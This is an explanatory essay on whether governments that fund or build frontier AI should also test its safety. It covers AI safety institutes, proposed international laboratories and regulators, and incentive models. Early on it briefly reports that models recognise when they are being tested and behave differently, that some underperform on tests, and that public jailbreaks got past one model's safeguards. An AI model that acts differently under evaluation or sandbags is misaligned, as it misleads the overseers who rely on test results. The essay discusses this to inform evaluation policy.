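# Separating the Government Bodies That Build Advanced AI from Those That Test Its Safety

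## Two government jobs: building advanced AI and testing it

Governments do two jobs in advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some public bodies train highly capable AI models, pay for them, or promote the industry that makes them. Others test such models for danger, for instance by checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid's computers. Britain and the United States announced the first specialised government bodies for this testing in November 2023. Both jobs have grown since then, sometimes within the same ministry, and people disagree over whether one body should do both.

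### Frontier models and how people test them

The models in question are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. A single frontier model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and plan a holiday. No fixed number marks the frontier. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a summit on AI safety in Britain in November 2023, refers to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). By that wording, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because better ones appear. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, with no threshold for size or computing power, and treats the boundary as moving with the tools and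 permissions that people give a model. Testers have to take this into account because a model that can control a web browser and a company's email poses different dangers from the same model when it can only answer questions.

States get drawn into building frontier models partly because the models are expensive. Developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about three and a half times a year since 2020, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). By the report's figures, nearly two thirds of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States and about a quarter from China. A government elsewhere that wants its own model will probably have to put in public money. This policy is usually called sovereign AI, meaning models, computing power and companies that a state builds or backs so as not to depend on foreign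 suppliers.

A safety evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Some evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. In others, called red-teaming, people play the attacker and adapt as they go. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes an early American example. In November 2024, the US government's testers published an evaluation of a new version of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development with those of its predecessor and two OpenAI models, and found that it had improved in every area. They also tried publicly available "jailbreaks", tricks for getting past safeguards, and the model gave answers it should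 have withheld.

Such a finding need not amount to a pass or a fail, and it needs a good deal of interpretation. Bengio and colleagues list the reasons: benchmark scores predict real behaviour poorly, some models do worse on a test than they could, and a red team that finds nothing may just have lacked time or access. Unlike a car in a crash test, a model can also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Models have become better at this, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that they recognise tests with an accuracy of up to 80 per cent. So somebody has to choose the tests, judge whether the model did as well as it could, and decide how worrying the result is. What that person stands to gain or lose matters at each step.

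### Why governments began to test models themselves

Before 2023, AI companies ran most safety evaluations, and a few non-profit groups also ran some. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of Britain's testing body, gives two main reasons for a government to run them too.

One reason for governments to test advanced AI is that some tests require knowledge only states hold. To find out whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work, the tester has to know the right answer, which may be classified. A company can hire excellent chemists but still be unable to show them classified information. The British government concluded that only governments could run evaluations on matters of national security.

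The other reason is that neither governments nor anyone else outside the companies could verify the companies' own test results. Most tests of the leading models took place inside the firms that made them, to no common standard. As Bengio and colleagues describe, developers still know things that outsiders do not, including what data went into a model, what safety problems came up along the way, and how the model did on internal tests. They also have internal systems more capable than the ones the public can use. Competition also discourages longer testing, since a firm that delays a release to do more of it may lose customers to a firm that does not.

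A government evaluator has some practical advantages. An evaluator's work depends heavily on model access, meaning what it may see and use. Access can range from the public interface to unreleased versions, training data and the model's weights (the numbers that make it up). Araujo and colleagues think it likely that being part of government helped the new bodies negotiate for access, because a company that refused might face stronger rules later. This seems plausible but is hard to test.

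The British founding paper also promised "external evaluations independent of commercial pressures". That promise rests on the assumption, easy to make in 2023, that a government has no stake of its own in how a model performs.

### Four ways for a state to be on the builder's side

A builder body is a public body whose job is to create, fund, buy into or promote advanced AI models. An evaluator body is a public body whose job is to test such models for dangerous abilities, dangerous behaviour or weak safeguards. A body has a dual mandate when it must both advance a technology and judge or police its safety. These terms describe jobs, so a single office can fit more than one.

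A state builds advanced AI most directly when it trains models itself, in a national laboratory or a public research institute. If the same body also tests those models, it has a conflict of interest, because a bad result reflects on colleagues, delays a scheduled project and may embarrass whoever announced it. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institution, describes itself in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) as pushing the frontiers of AI, and in the same document its researchers grade frontier models on seven areas of risk. They found that newer models scored worse than older ones on several measures of safety. Holding both jobs evidently does not stop a laboratory from publishing bad news about the field in general, but it is harder for a laboratory to publish bad news about its own next model.

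A state can instead finance developers or own part of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes four institutions, including an American-led public-private partnership for AI, with government safety institutes running the evaluations. The conflict of interest here is financial, because a damaging report can lower the value of the state's holding, and the minister who approved the investment has to explain the loss. Ownership can lead officials to be too lenient with the models of firms the state has invested in and too strict with those of competitors.

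The interests of a state that merely buys or uses AI systems are more mixed. A customer has good reasons to want honest testing, and before signing a contract a ministry may be the most demanding tester around. After signing, things look different. If hospitals or security agencies have come to rely on a model, a serious flaw means that somebody must switch off a service or admit to a poor purchase. A customer also cares mostly about whether the product works for the customer, and a model can serve a tax office very well while helping strangers to write malicious software. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the British government would use frontier AI in its own cyber defence, after pilots that helped to find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses. The same announcement reported that government scientists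 were evaluating the newest models. Nothing about that is improper, but the government now needs these models to be good as well as needing to know whether they are. (A department that uses a chatbot for its correspondence is not a builder body in the sense above. A large enough contract can give it some of the same interests.)

Promotion is the least visible of the four. A ministry can want an AI industry to flourish without owning a share or buying a licence. The resulting conflict of interest covers every company at once, though it may look weak because no single test result does the ministry much harm. It affects the tone and timing of reports more than any particular finding, since an alarming report can scare off investors or strengthen the case for regulation. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes critics who feared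 that the American testing body's findings "could be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry". The critics were warning of a risk and did not point to an altered report. Bengio and colleagues describe the wider pressure behind such worries. Governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important, and safety measures that slow development look like a disadvantage to a country that thinks its rivals are not adopting them.

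Most governments with an interest in AI are on the builder's side in more than one of these ways. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes it policy to promote AI innovation, directs officials to help agencies, rural hospitals and community banks get access to frontier models where appropriate, and sets up classified tests of what the models can do in cyberattacks. The distinction between these interests matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a government that sells its shares in a developer no longer has that financial stake, but it still wants a successful national industry.

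### Testing, setting standards and deciding on release

"Checking" an AI model can loosely mean any of three jobs: testing what the model does, setting standards for how to run the tests and how much danger is too much, and deciding whether to release the model to the public. A body can do any one of these without the others. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has ranked facial recognition software by accuracy since 2017, and developers submit their products voluntarily. The American road safety agency does more than test. It crashes cars into walls and publishes the results, and it also sets national standards.

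Most government testing of frontier models falls to AI safety institutes, which are technical government bodies whose main work is to evaluate advanced models. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues described the first three, in Britain, the United States and Japan, as small, expert and focused on safety, with evaluations central to all their other work. The institutes tested models, researched better ways to test them, helped draw up guidelines, and shared knowledge between companies, ministries and other countries. None had regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues counted this partly as an advantage, since a body that cannot forbid anything stays out of many political fights and can work closely with companies, but they also recorded the criticism that closeness to industry might affect an institute's impartiality.

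The first government institutes for evaluating AI sat within ministries that exist in good part to help industries grow. Britain's was in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the American one in the Department of Commerce, and Japan's under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The British institute's founding paper stated the hope that it would pave the way for wider adoption of AI and deepen the country's stake in the technology. The first evaluators therefore started out close to the work of promoting AI, however independent their staff were. Britain has since moved its institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), to the Cabinet Office.

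More governments have set up bodies of this kind, and the word "safety" is being dropped from the names. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the international network of these bodies now has members in nine countries and the European Union, and has replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its title with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science".

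Companies still mostly decide whether to release their models. The British institute took no responsibility for release decisions when it began, and no law requiring evaluations had passed in Britain by early 2026, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, urged, but did not order, developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. The American order of June 2026 lets companies give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before wider sharing, and states that nothing in the section creates a licensing requirement. The European Union's AI Office is the main exception that Araujo and colleagues describe, because it evaluates general-purpose models and also regulates the AI market. Evaluators without a veto still have some influence, because companies and governments rely partly on evaluations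 in important release decisions. A mistaken or softened result can therefore have wide effects.

Combining two of the three jobs creates a separate problem. Under the American order, the director of the National Security Agency, the country's electronic intelligence service, both helps set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that this leaves no outsider able to catch errors, and proposes that independent federally funded research centres assess the models. Her objection is about how to divide the work of checking, so it would hold even if the government had no interest in building AI. A country could follow her advice in full and still leave its testers under a minister who also funds a national model.

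### When the builder and the tester are both public

Much of the public argument about AI safety is about whether companies should test their own models, or "mark their own homework". A familiar answer is to bring in an outside tester, and a government institute is an obvious candidate. But if the government has a dual mandate to build advanced AI and test it, its evaluators work for a government that wants the model to succeed, even though they are outside the company.

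Suppose a technology ministry in a mid-sized country spends 300 million euros on a national language model, which hospitals will start using in September. The law also requires the ministry to test the model and publish the results. In July, its testers report that simply rewording a request gets past the safeguards in one attempt out of eight, and that the model then gives advice on drug doses that it should refuse to give. The minister can publish this finding and either postpone the launch or go ahead. She can ask for another round of tests with more typical questions, which is reasonable and will probably produce a better result. Or her office can truthfully write that the safeguards "held in the large majority of cases".

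The minister must answer to parliament for both the 300 million and the test report, and a frank report makes the spending harder to defend. This conflict exists even if nobody lies and the testers are as good as any in the world. If a foreign company had built the model without public money, she would lose little by printing "one in eight" on the first page. Moving the testers to another ministry would stop her from editing their report, but both ministers would still sit in the cabinet that approved the budget. Requiring AI companies to hire outside auditors would not address this conflict, because no company in the story is hiding anything.

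## Proposals that would keep builders and testers apart

Most people who have designed new institutions for AI were worried about companies or countries racing one another. Few were thinking of a minister with a national model to defend. Their designs still tend to assign building and testing to different bodies. Some authors explain why, while others simply assign each job to its own body, which implies a separation without arguing for it.

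### An international laboratory with an agency beside it

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that international bodies might perform and sorts them into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agree on, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them, and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would spread access to advanced AI and could develop it. An AI Safety Project would give researchers the computing power and models they need for safety research.

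This plan assigns building and auditing to different bodies, but the separation is only implied. Ho and colleagues grouped functions that fitted well together and had precedents in existing organisations, and they wrote that the functions could be divided in other ways. Their precedents also suggest that they weren't treating separation as a principle, because they use the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for the governance organisation and the same agency's nuclear fuel bank as a model for the collaborative.

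*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes sorting AI systems into four tiers of risk. Systems of negligible risk would need no common rules, and developers of systems with manageable risk would need a licence. Only an international joint laboratory could develop systems in the next tier, and nobody could develop those in the top tier until safety methods improve. The proposal also includes a political council, a scientific commission that assesses risks, an agency that sets and enforces standards, and an adjudicator for disputes. The laboratory could train a model above the licensing limit only if the council authorised it on the agency's recommendation.

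Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue for a joint laboratory because competitors in a race cut corners on safety, but they give no reason for keeping the agency out of the laboratory. The permission rule is still a real check, since the laboratory cannot approve its own projects. The proposal is weaker at the top, where the council would have a dual mandate. It would set both the risk thresholds and the priorities for joint AI development, and it would take advice from the laboratory as well as the agency. The list of functions also does not explicitly assign any body to test the laboratory's own models, though the commission's risk assessments come close.

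ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), proposes a similar pair of bodies in *A Narrow Path* (2024), written by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. The plan would first prevent superintelligence for twenty years and then create international institutions, including a laboratory called GUARD and an oversight commission. An earlier paper that Miotti wrote with Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), proposes a starker design. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to do advanced AI research, and a global ban on large training runs would make such work illegal everywhere else. Its four core characteristics are exclusivity, safety focus, security and collective action, and they do not include an outside inspector.

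How much the lack of an inspector matters depends on where the laboratory's monopoly begins. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the proposed thresholds, most of which are stated as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Bilge would start the monopoly of a Joint AI Safety Laboratory at 10²³ operations, and Miotti and Akash Wasil would start MAGIC's at 10²⁴. European Union law counts a general-purpose model as a systemic risk above 10²⁵, so under either proposal only the public laboratory could build models in that class. Whoever tested the most dangerous models would then have only one developer to test and no rival to compare it with. Scholefield and colleagues instead propose a treaty that relies on the testers, in which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development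 if the risks were unacceptable.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also only implies the separation: the American-led partnership is separate from domestic regulation. That regulation would start with risk assessments before training and expand in phases until models needed approval before release.

### Laboratories outside any one government

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies that would build powerful AI to defend people against "rogue" AI systems, meaning dangerous ones that try to carry out harmful goals. Governments would provide most of the funding but would not run the laboratories. Bengio explicitly warns of conflicts of interest that could make safety a lower priority. Investors, he argues, would push a laboratory to expand its market, and an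 AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has far fewer commercial uses. Governments might want the technology for military or economic dominance, or for use against opponents at home. He would therefore give the laboratories a single mission, forbid them to use AI for dominance, and have democracies negotiate the funding jointly.

Bengio's proposal separates the builder from the state rather than from the tester. An umbrella organisation would set the laboratories' safety standards while also helping them succeed, by coordinating their work and perhaps pooling some of their money and computing power. A globally representative body would set standards for all countries, including those outside the network. Bengio relies more on having several laboratories of similar ability that share their progress, so that if one produced a rogue AI, the others would have systems to match it.

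He also wants much of the research to stay secret, because publishing defences would help attackers get round them. That seems right, but secrecy would mean hardly anyone outside the network could check the work.

### What a single state could copy

The CIGI plan's permission rule would be easy to adapt to national law. A public laboratory would propose a training run, a separate agency would recommend for or against it, and the cabinet or parliament would decide.

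A national version of this arrangement would be weaker than the international one. On an international council, many governments would watch a laboratory that none of them controlled alone, and any government that doubted a test result could have its own scientists challenge it. No member of a cabinet that has approved the money for a national model is in that position. A state that wants its tester to be free of the builder's interests has to find challengers elsewhere, such as in an opposition party or among officials whom ministers cannot easily dismiss.

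Separation is a matter of degree. At the lowest degree, a single team builds and tests. Greater separation divides the work between two units of one body, then two bodies under one minister, then two ministries. At the highest degree, an independent body created by statute does the testing.

The most far-reaching proposal is ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which asks the US Congress to turn the US AI Safety Institute into an independent agency outside the Department of Commerce. The president would nominate its commissioners for staggered terms, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. The agency would license large training runs, big data centres and applications, and could collect fees from the companies it regulates. Its board could order dangerous models shut down. In a version for other countries, ControlAI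 proposes the same change for every national AI safety institute.

ControlAI does not insist strongly on moving the institute out of the Commerce Department. In a footnote, it grants that the move has a wide range of advantages and drawbacks, and that Congress might leave the institute where it is or put it in another department, such as Energy or Homeland Security. The Energy Department runs national laboratories, so that choice could put the testers in the same department as a public builder. ControlAI recommends against only the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard to work with AI companies. It does not argue that a department that promotes an industry will go easy on that industry's products. It focuses on private developers and leaves open who would license a model that the government had trained itself.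 The new agency would also both set the standards and apply them, a combination much like the one Mingyan Liu criticises in the American order of June 2026.

*A Narrow Path* proposes that every country joining its treaty have regulators with some independence from political decisions. This would be difficult in China, where the Communist Party leads the ministries and regulators have given in to political pressure before. China's civil nuclear industry offers a partial substitute for that independence, since its supervisors work within Party-led ministries but alongside international inspectors.

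### Checks inside a single state project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the American government has brought all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project under its direct control. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. She takes no position on whether the government should do this, but asks what could make such a project less dangerous. Several of her answers are checks inside the project.

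The most powerful of them is a civilian-led board of technical experts, which Congress would authorise by law to approve or forbid large training runs and certain uses of new models inside the project. She bases it on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees America's nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no party may hold more than three seats. The Energy Department must give that board access and respond to its recommendations, but it can reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AGI board's decisions to be binding. At each checkpoint, such as before training begins or before staff start using a model, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. She contrasts this with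 the Manhattan Project, where a panel of four physicists advised the committee on nuclear policy but were not full members and could not bind it.

She would place two teams below the board. Auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check whether the project followed its own safety rules and whether those rules worked. A risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint but have no say in what to do about it.

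The case for a separate risk team goes back to a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, which dealt mainly with hazardous chemicals. As Hastings-Woodhouse recounts, the report distinguished assessing a risk, which means describing it as accurately as possible, from managing it, which involves value judgements about what is worth the danger. Blurring the two can distort the estimate and make people doubt it. The council did not recommend separate staffs, however, because it feared that they would communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the risk team should do nothing but assess risk, because the stakes are so high and rivalry with other countries is so likely to distort people's sense of the danger. She suggests regular meetings between the teams, perhaps weekly, to keep them informed. That would help, although it would also expose the risk team to the project's deadlines, which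 it is supposed to disregard.

The great advantage of inside checks is that insiders find out early. A model might be dangerous before its training is finished, when no outside tester has seen it. In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, even a junior engineer could halt a training run, and increasingly senior people would have to agree to keep it halted. Reports of dangerous abilities would go to the leadership, the auditors and the risk team. For urgent warnings, she points to CRITIC, the system American agencies use to alert the president to a crisis. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An outside evaluator with a month's access to a finished model has no comparable way to give early warning.

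An inside check cannot easily question the project's purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety and leaves strategy to others, but she concedes that there is no clear line between the two, since fear of a rival may unintentionally lead members to tolerate more risk. If the board follows the nuclear model, its members would be chosen by the president, who wants the project to succeed. Recruiting them would also be difficult, because the project may already employ most of the people who understand the models. Outsiders would see little of the evidence. Inspectors general report to Congress, and the Defense Department's reports then become public, but without material that might threaten national security. The board could stop a training run the same day, but foreign governments and voters would have to trust its judgment that the next one was safe.

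### A standards body that the industry pays for

Another way to move testing out of a ministry is to hand it to the industry. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led Frontier AI Standards Body. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, and a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Companies would submit their models to the new body up to thirty days before release, and it would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required for releasing a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

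Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think such a body could work, but not if industry alone funds it. They compare that arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose debt they rate, a practice that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's safeguard is a board on which public members outnumber industry members. Nguyen and colleagues doubt this is enough, because the public members' interests can shift over time and change the board's direction.

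One proposal would divide the work and its funding into three parts. Companies would not fund the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. They would pay for shared test infrastructure, the common tools that make results from different evaluators comparable. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. For example, the research organisation RAND, which can handle classified work, could do so together with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. This division is sensible because company money does little harm when it buys equipment that every evaluator uses, but a good deal of harm when it pays for the definition of a pass. Companies would also have to promise funding and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either one.

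Nguyen and colleagues wrote this proposal to prevent conflicts of interest in industry, and it needs an extra rule where the state also builds models. If companies may not pay for the specifications, governments are an obvious alternative, but the ministry that pays may have a national model of its own. RAND does much of its research for the American government. To be consistent, the ban on developers' money would also have to cover government bodies that build models. The division also spreads experts over three sets of institutions, even though Nguyen and colleagues call talent the scarcest resource.

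### What separation is supposed to protect

The most familiar reason for separation is that findings may be biased. Bengio worries about bias in laboratories that answer to investors or governments, Hastings-Woodhouse about bias in risk estimates made under pressure from a race, and Nguyen and colleagues about bias in evaluators who depend on fees. They say less about how bias arises inside a public body. This reason also depends the most on facts about testing. If outsiders could easily repeat a test, they would soon discover a biased finding, and it would matter less which body the tester belonged to.

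Concentration of power would be a problem even if every test were conducted honestly. Bengio argues that superhuman AI would give whoever controls it more power than anyone has had before, including elected governments, which could use it for surveillance, policing and war. Safety rules can make this worse, because if only a few laboratories may work on the most dangerous systems, the people who run them become very powerful. If one democracy held the best systems and then fell into authoritarian rule, everyone else would be in danger as well.

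Bengio does not apply this to public testers, but it extends easily to them. If a body builds the strongest models and is the only one to test them, it decides how much parliament knows about what they can do. With a separate evaluator, a second institution also knows what the models can do.

Separating testers from builders is a modest protection, since an evaluator that can neither publish its findings nor refuse permission does little to limit anyone. But an evaluator with the power to shut models down, as ControlAI proposes, would itself be a concentration of power. Hastings-Woodhouse confines her board to technical safety partly for that reason, and leaves the wider problem of power out of her paper. The proposals also disagree about how many builders there should be. MAGIC and the CIGI laboratory would gather the riskiest work in one place to end the race, whereas Bengio wants several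 laboratories so that no single failure is fatal. People who fear racing most will accept a monopoly and try to put checks on it, while those who fear tyranny or a single catastrophic mistake will want more builders, however good the checks are.

The public can distrust findings even when they are correct, which was part of the National Research Council's concern in 1983. Separating builders from testers would help with that. Nguyen and colleagues also complain that the public will not trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Separation would not fix this, because an independent tester could still test for the wrong things.

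Of the reasons for separating builders from testers, credibility abroad may be the one that separation serves least. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as a judge of international standards, and they would reserve seats for allied governments from the start. A state that builds its own models has a harder task, because it would be vouching for a product it also wants other countries to adopt. An official in Seoul deciding whether to allow such a model in Korean hospitals has little reason to care that its builders and testers work for different ministries of the same foreign government. She would probably want Korean scientists to test it, or at least to observe the tests.

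## How a shared mandate can weaken testing

In a theory economists developed for schoolteachers, sales staff and building contractors, a shared mandate can weaken or strengthen testing, depending on how the two jobs affect each other. It can weaken testing even if nobody in the agency is corrupt or lazy. This theory is more exact about when builders test badly than people who want to separate them from testers, who often take bad testing for granted.

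### One agency with two jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employers who give a worker several tasks but can measure some better than others. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills that appear in exams. Rewards make people work harder, but a bonus for one duty can also harm the others by drawing attention away from them.

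A simple version of this model fits a government agency that both builds AI and tests it. Let e₁ be the agency's effort on building and e₂ its effort on testing. Each unit of effort earns a reward, b₁ for building and b₂ for testing. In a public agency the reward is seldom cash. The legal scholar Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, mentions budgets, the scope of an agency's powers, and the threat of unpleasant hearings before Congress. Effort also has a cost:

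C = ½(e₁² + e₂²) + g·e₁·e₂

Because of the squares, each extra unit of effort on a job costs more than the last. The number g, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how work on one job affects the cost of work on the other. If g is positive, that cost rises, perhaps because both jobs need the same engineers and computers. If g is negative, it falls, perhaps because people who trained an AI model know where to look for its weaknesses.

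The agency wants the largest possible surplus of rewards over costs, b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ − C. It therefore adds effort to each job until the next unit costs exactly what it earns:

b₁ = e₁ + g·e₂
b₂ = e₂ + g·e₁

The first equation gives e₁ = b₁ − g·e₂. Putting that into the second leaves b₂ − g·b₁ = (1 − g²)·e₂, and the same steps work for e₁. The result is:

e₁ = (b₁ − g·b₂)/(1 − g²)
e₂ = (b₂ − g·b₁)/(1 − g²)

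In the formula, the effort an agency puts into testing depends partly on its reward for building. When the two jobs compete, a minister who praises the agency more for its new AI model leads it to put less effort into testing, even though the reward for testing hasn't changed.

Suppose that building earns 1 per unit and testing earns 0.6. An agency that only tests has no building to interfere with its work, so it stops at e₂ = 0.6, and an agency that only builds stops at e₁ = 1. The formulas give the figures for a joint agency:

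| Arrangement | Effort on building | Effort on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate agencies | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Joint agency, jobs compete (g = 0.5) | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Joint agency, jobs help each other (g = −0.5) | 1.73 | 1.47 |

When the jobs compete, the joint agency does less than a quarter as much testing as a separate tester would, while its building hardly falls. If g rises to 0.6, testing stops. When the jobs help each other, the joint agency does more than twice as much testing as the separate tester, and more building too.

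Other rewards would give other numbers, but as long as the joint agency does some of both jobs, the sign of g determines which arrangement tests more. Much of the dispute about shared mandates is therefore about the sign of g, which nobody seems to have measured for an AI agency. The sign may also depend on the time span. In the month before a launch, testers and builders need the same computers and engineers, so g is probably positive. Over several years, though, what each group learns may make the other's work easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom don't resolve the question either, because for most of their paper they assume that all tasks draw on one pool of attention, which they list among its limitations.

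### Paying more for testing

The comparison above keeps the rewards the same in every arrangement, but a government could change them. When g is 0.5, raising the reward for testing from 0.6 to 0.95 brings the joint agency's testing up to 0.6, though its building falls to 0.7. The government would have to set the rewards at 1.3 for building and 1.1 for testing to get as much of both from the joint agency as from two separate agencies.

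So better rewards can achieve the same result as separation, but with a greater burden of effort. By the formula for C, that burden would be 0.98 for the joint agency, compared with a total of 0.68 for the two separate agencies. If the jobs helped each other, with g at −0.5, a joint agency could do the same work with a burden of 0.38. These figures exclude the expense of running a second agency, with its own director and computers.

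A bigger difficulty is that a government can only reward good testing if it can tell it from bad. A minister can count finished models and users, but a careful test report that finds no danger looks much like a careless one. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when two tasks compete and one is impossible to measure, the only way to encourage the unmeasurable task is to weaken the reward for the other. In the example, if the reward for testing is stuck at 0.6, the government would have to cut the reward for building to 0.3 to get a proper amount of testing, and at that point the agency would stop building.

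"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains why homeowners rarely offer a remodeling contractor a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can check the date but not how careful the contractor was, so the bonus would encourage the contractor to take less care in order to finish on time. A minister who publicly commits an AI agency to a September launch gives it a similar incentive to meet the date at the expense of careful testing.

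When an employer has two workers, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving one the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and the other the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker rewards. This argues fairly directly for a separate evaluator body with steady funding. However, they warn that an employer cannot always separate tasks, and give output and quality as an example. Similarly, engineers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests have to keep checking whether it does, so the builder will do some of the testing under any arrangement.

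Biber applies this theory to American government agencies, arguing that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure when it conflicts with one that is easier to measure. This can happen even if industry has no influence over the agency and its staff want exactly what Congress wants. His main case is the US Forest Service, which must look after wildlife, water and recreation as well as timber. Timber is easy to count, and for decades the service judged its employees by how much of it they produced. Hiring reinforced this focus, since over 90% of the service's professional staff in the 1950s were foresters. An AI agency that hires mostly people who love building models could neglect safety testing in the same way, even if no one intended it.

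Biber also doubts that splitting an agency often solves the problem, although Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. Separate agencies for logging, mining and grazing on the same land would need a coordinator, who would face the original conflict. In a government with one body for building AI and another for testing it, the coordinator is whichever minister or cabinet oversees both.

### A biased decision from an honest estimate

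However thorough the tests are, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose that an official gains V = 1 from the release of a model, in credit for a successful launch. If the model causes a disaster, the harm to society is H = 20, of which the official personally feels a share s. When the probability of disaster is p, releasing the model costs her p·s·H on average. She holds it back only if that exceeds V, which means only if

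p > V/(sH)

An official who feels the whole harm (s = 1) holds back any model with a risk above 1/20, or 5 per cent. One who feels a quarter of it (s = 0.25) holds back only models with a risk above 20 per cent. If society also gains 1 from the release, 5 per cent is the right threshold, and the second official will release models that she should have stopped, even if she reads the test results perfectly. For example, she would release a model with a risk of 12 per cent, although the average harm is 2.4 and the gain is 1.

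The value of s might be small for ordinary reasons. The harm could come years later, when the official has another job, or it could fall mostly on other countries. Her own loss is also limited, because she can lose her post only once. If she can feel at most 5 units of harm, however bad the disaster, then raising the possible harm from 20 units to 200 lowers the right threshold to half a per cent but leaves hers at 20 per cent. The gap is widest for the worst disasters, which government testing of AI is largely meant to prevent.

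Moving the decision to a separate body barely changes s, the share of the harm the official feels. It mainly reduces V, her gain from a release, because an official elsewhere gets less credit for the launch. If she gains 0.25 and still feels a quarter of the harm, her threshold is back at 5 per cent. But separation can reduce V too far. An official who gains only 0.05 would stop any model with a risk above 1 per cent. She would therefore stop a model with a risk of 3 per cent, even though its average harm of 0.6 is less than its benefit. An evaluator who gets blamed for every accident but gets no credit for useful products will probably be too cautious.

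Most AI safety institutes cannot block a release, so their staff apply a threshold like this when they decide whether to call a finding serious. The numbers here are only illustrative, because nobody has good estimates of V or s for officials who deal with AI, and estimates of H vary enormously.

### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to prefer two investigators with opposite causes, like the prosecution and the defence in a trial, to a neutral evaluator. The argument is about how to get people to look for evidence.

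*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) models a decision-maker who can move in one direction, move in the other, or keep the status quo. For AI, these options might be withdrawing a model, releasing it to everyone, or continuing a limited trial. There may be evidence for withdrawal, release, both or neither, and looking for either kind takes effort. If both kinds are found, they cancel out and the trial continues. Outsiders cannot verify how good the evidence is, so the decision-maker cannot write a contract that rewards its quality and has to base rewards on the decision itself.

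If a neutral investigator finds strong evidence on both sides, the decision and her reward are the same as if she had done no work.

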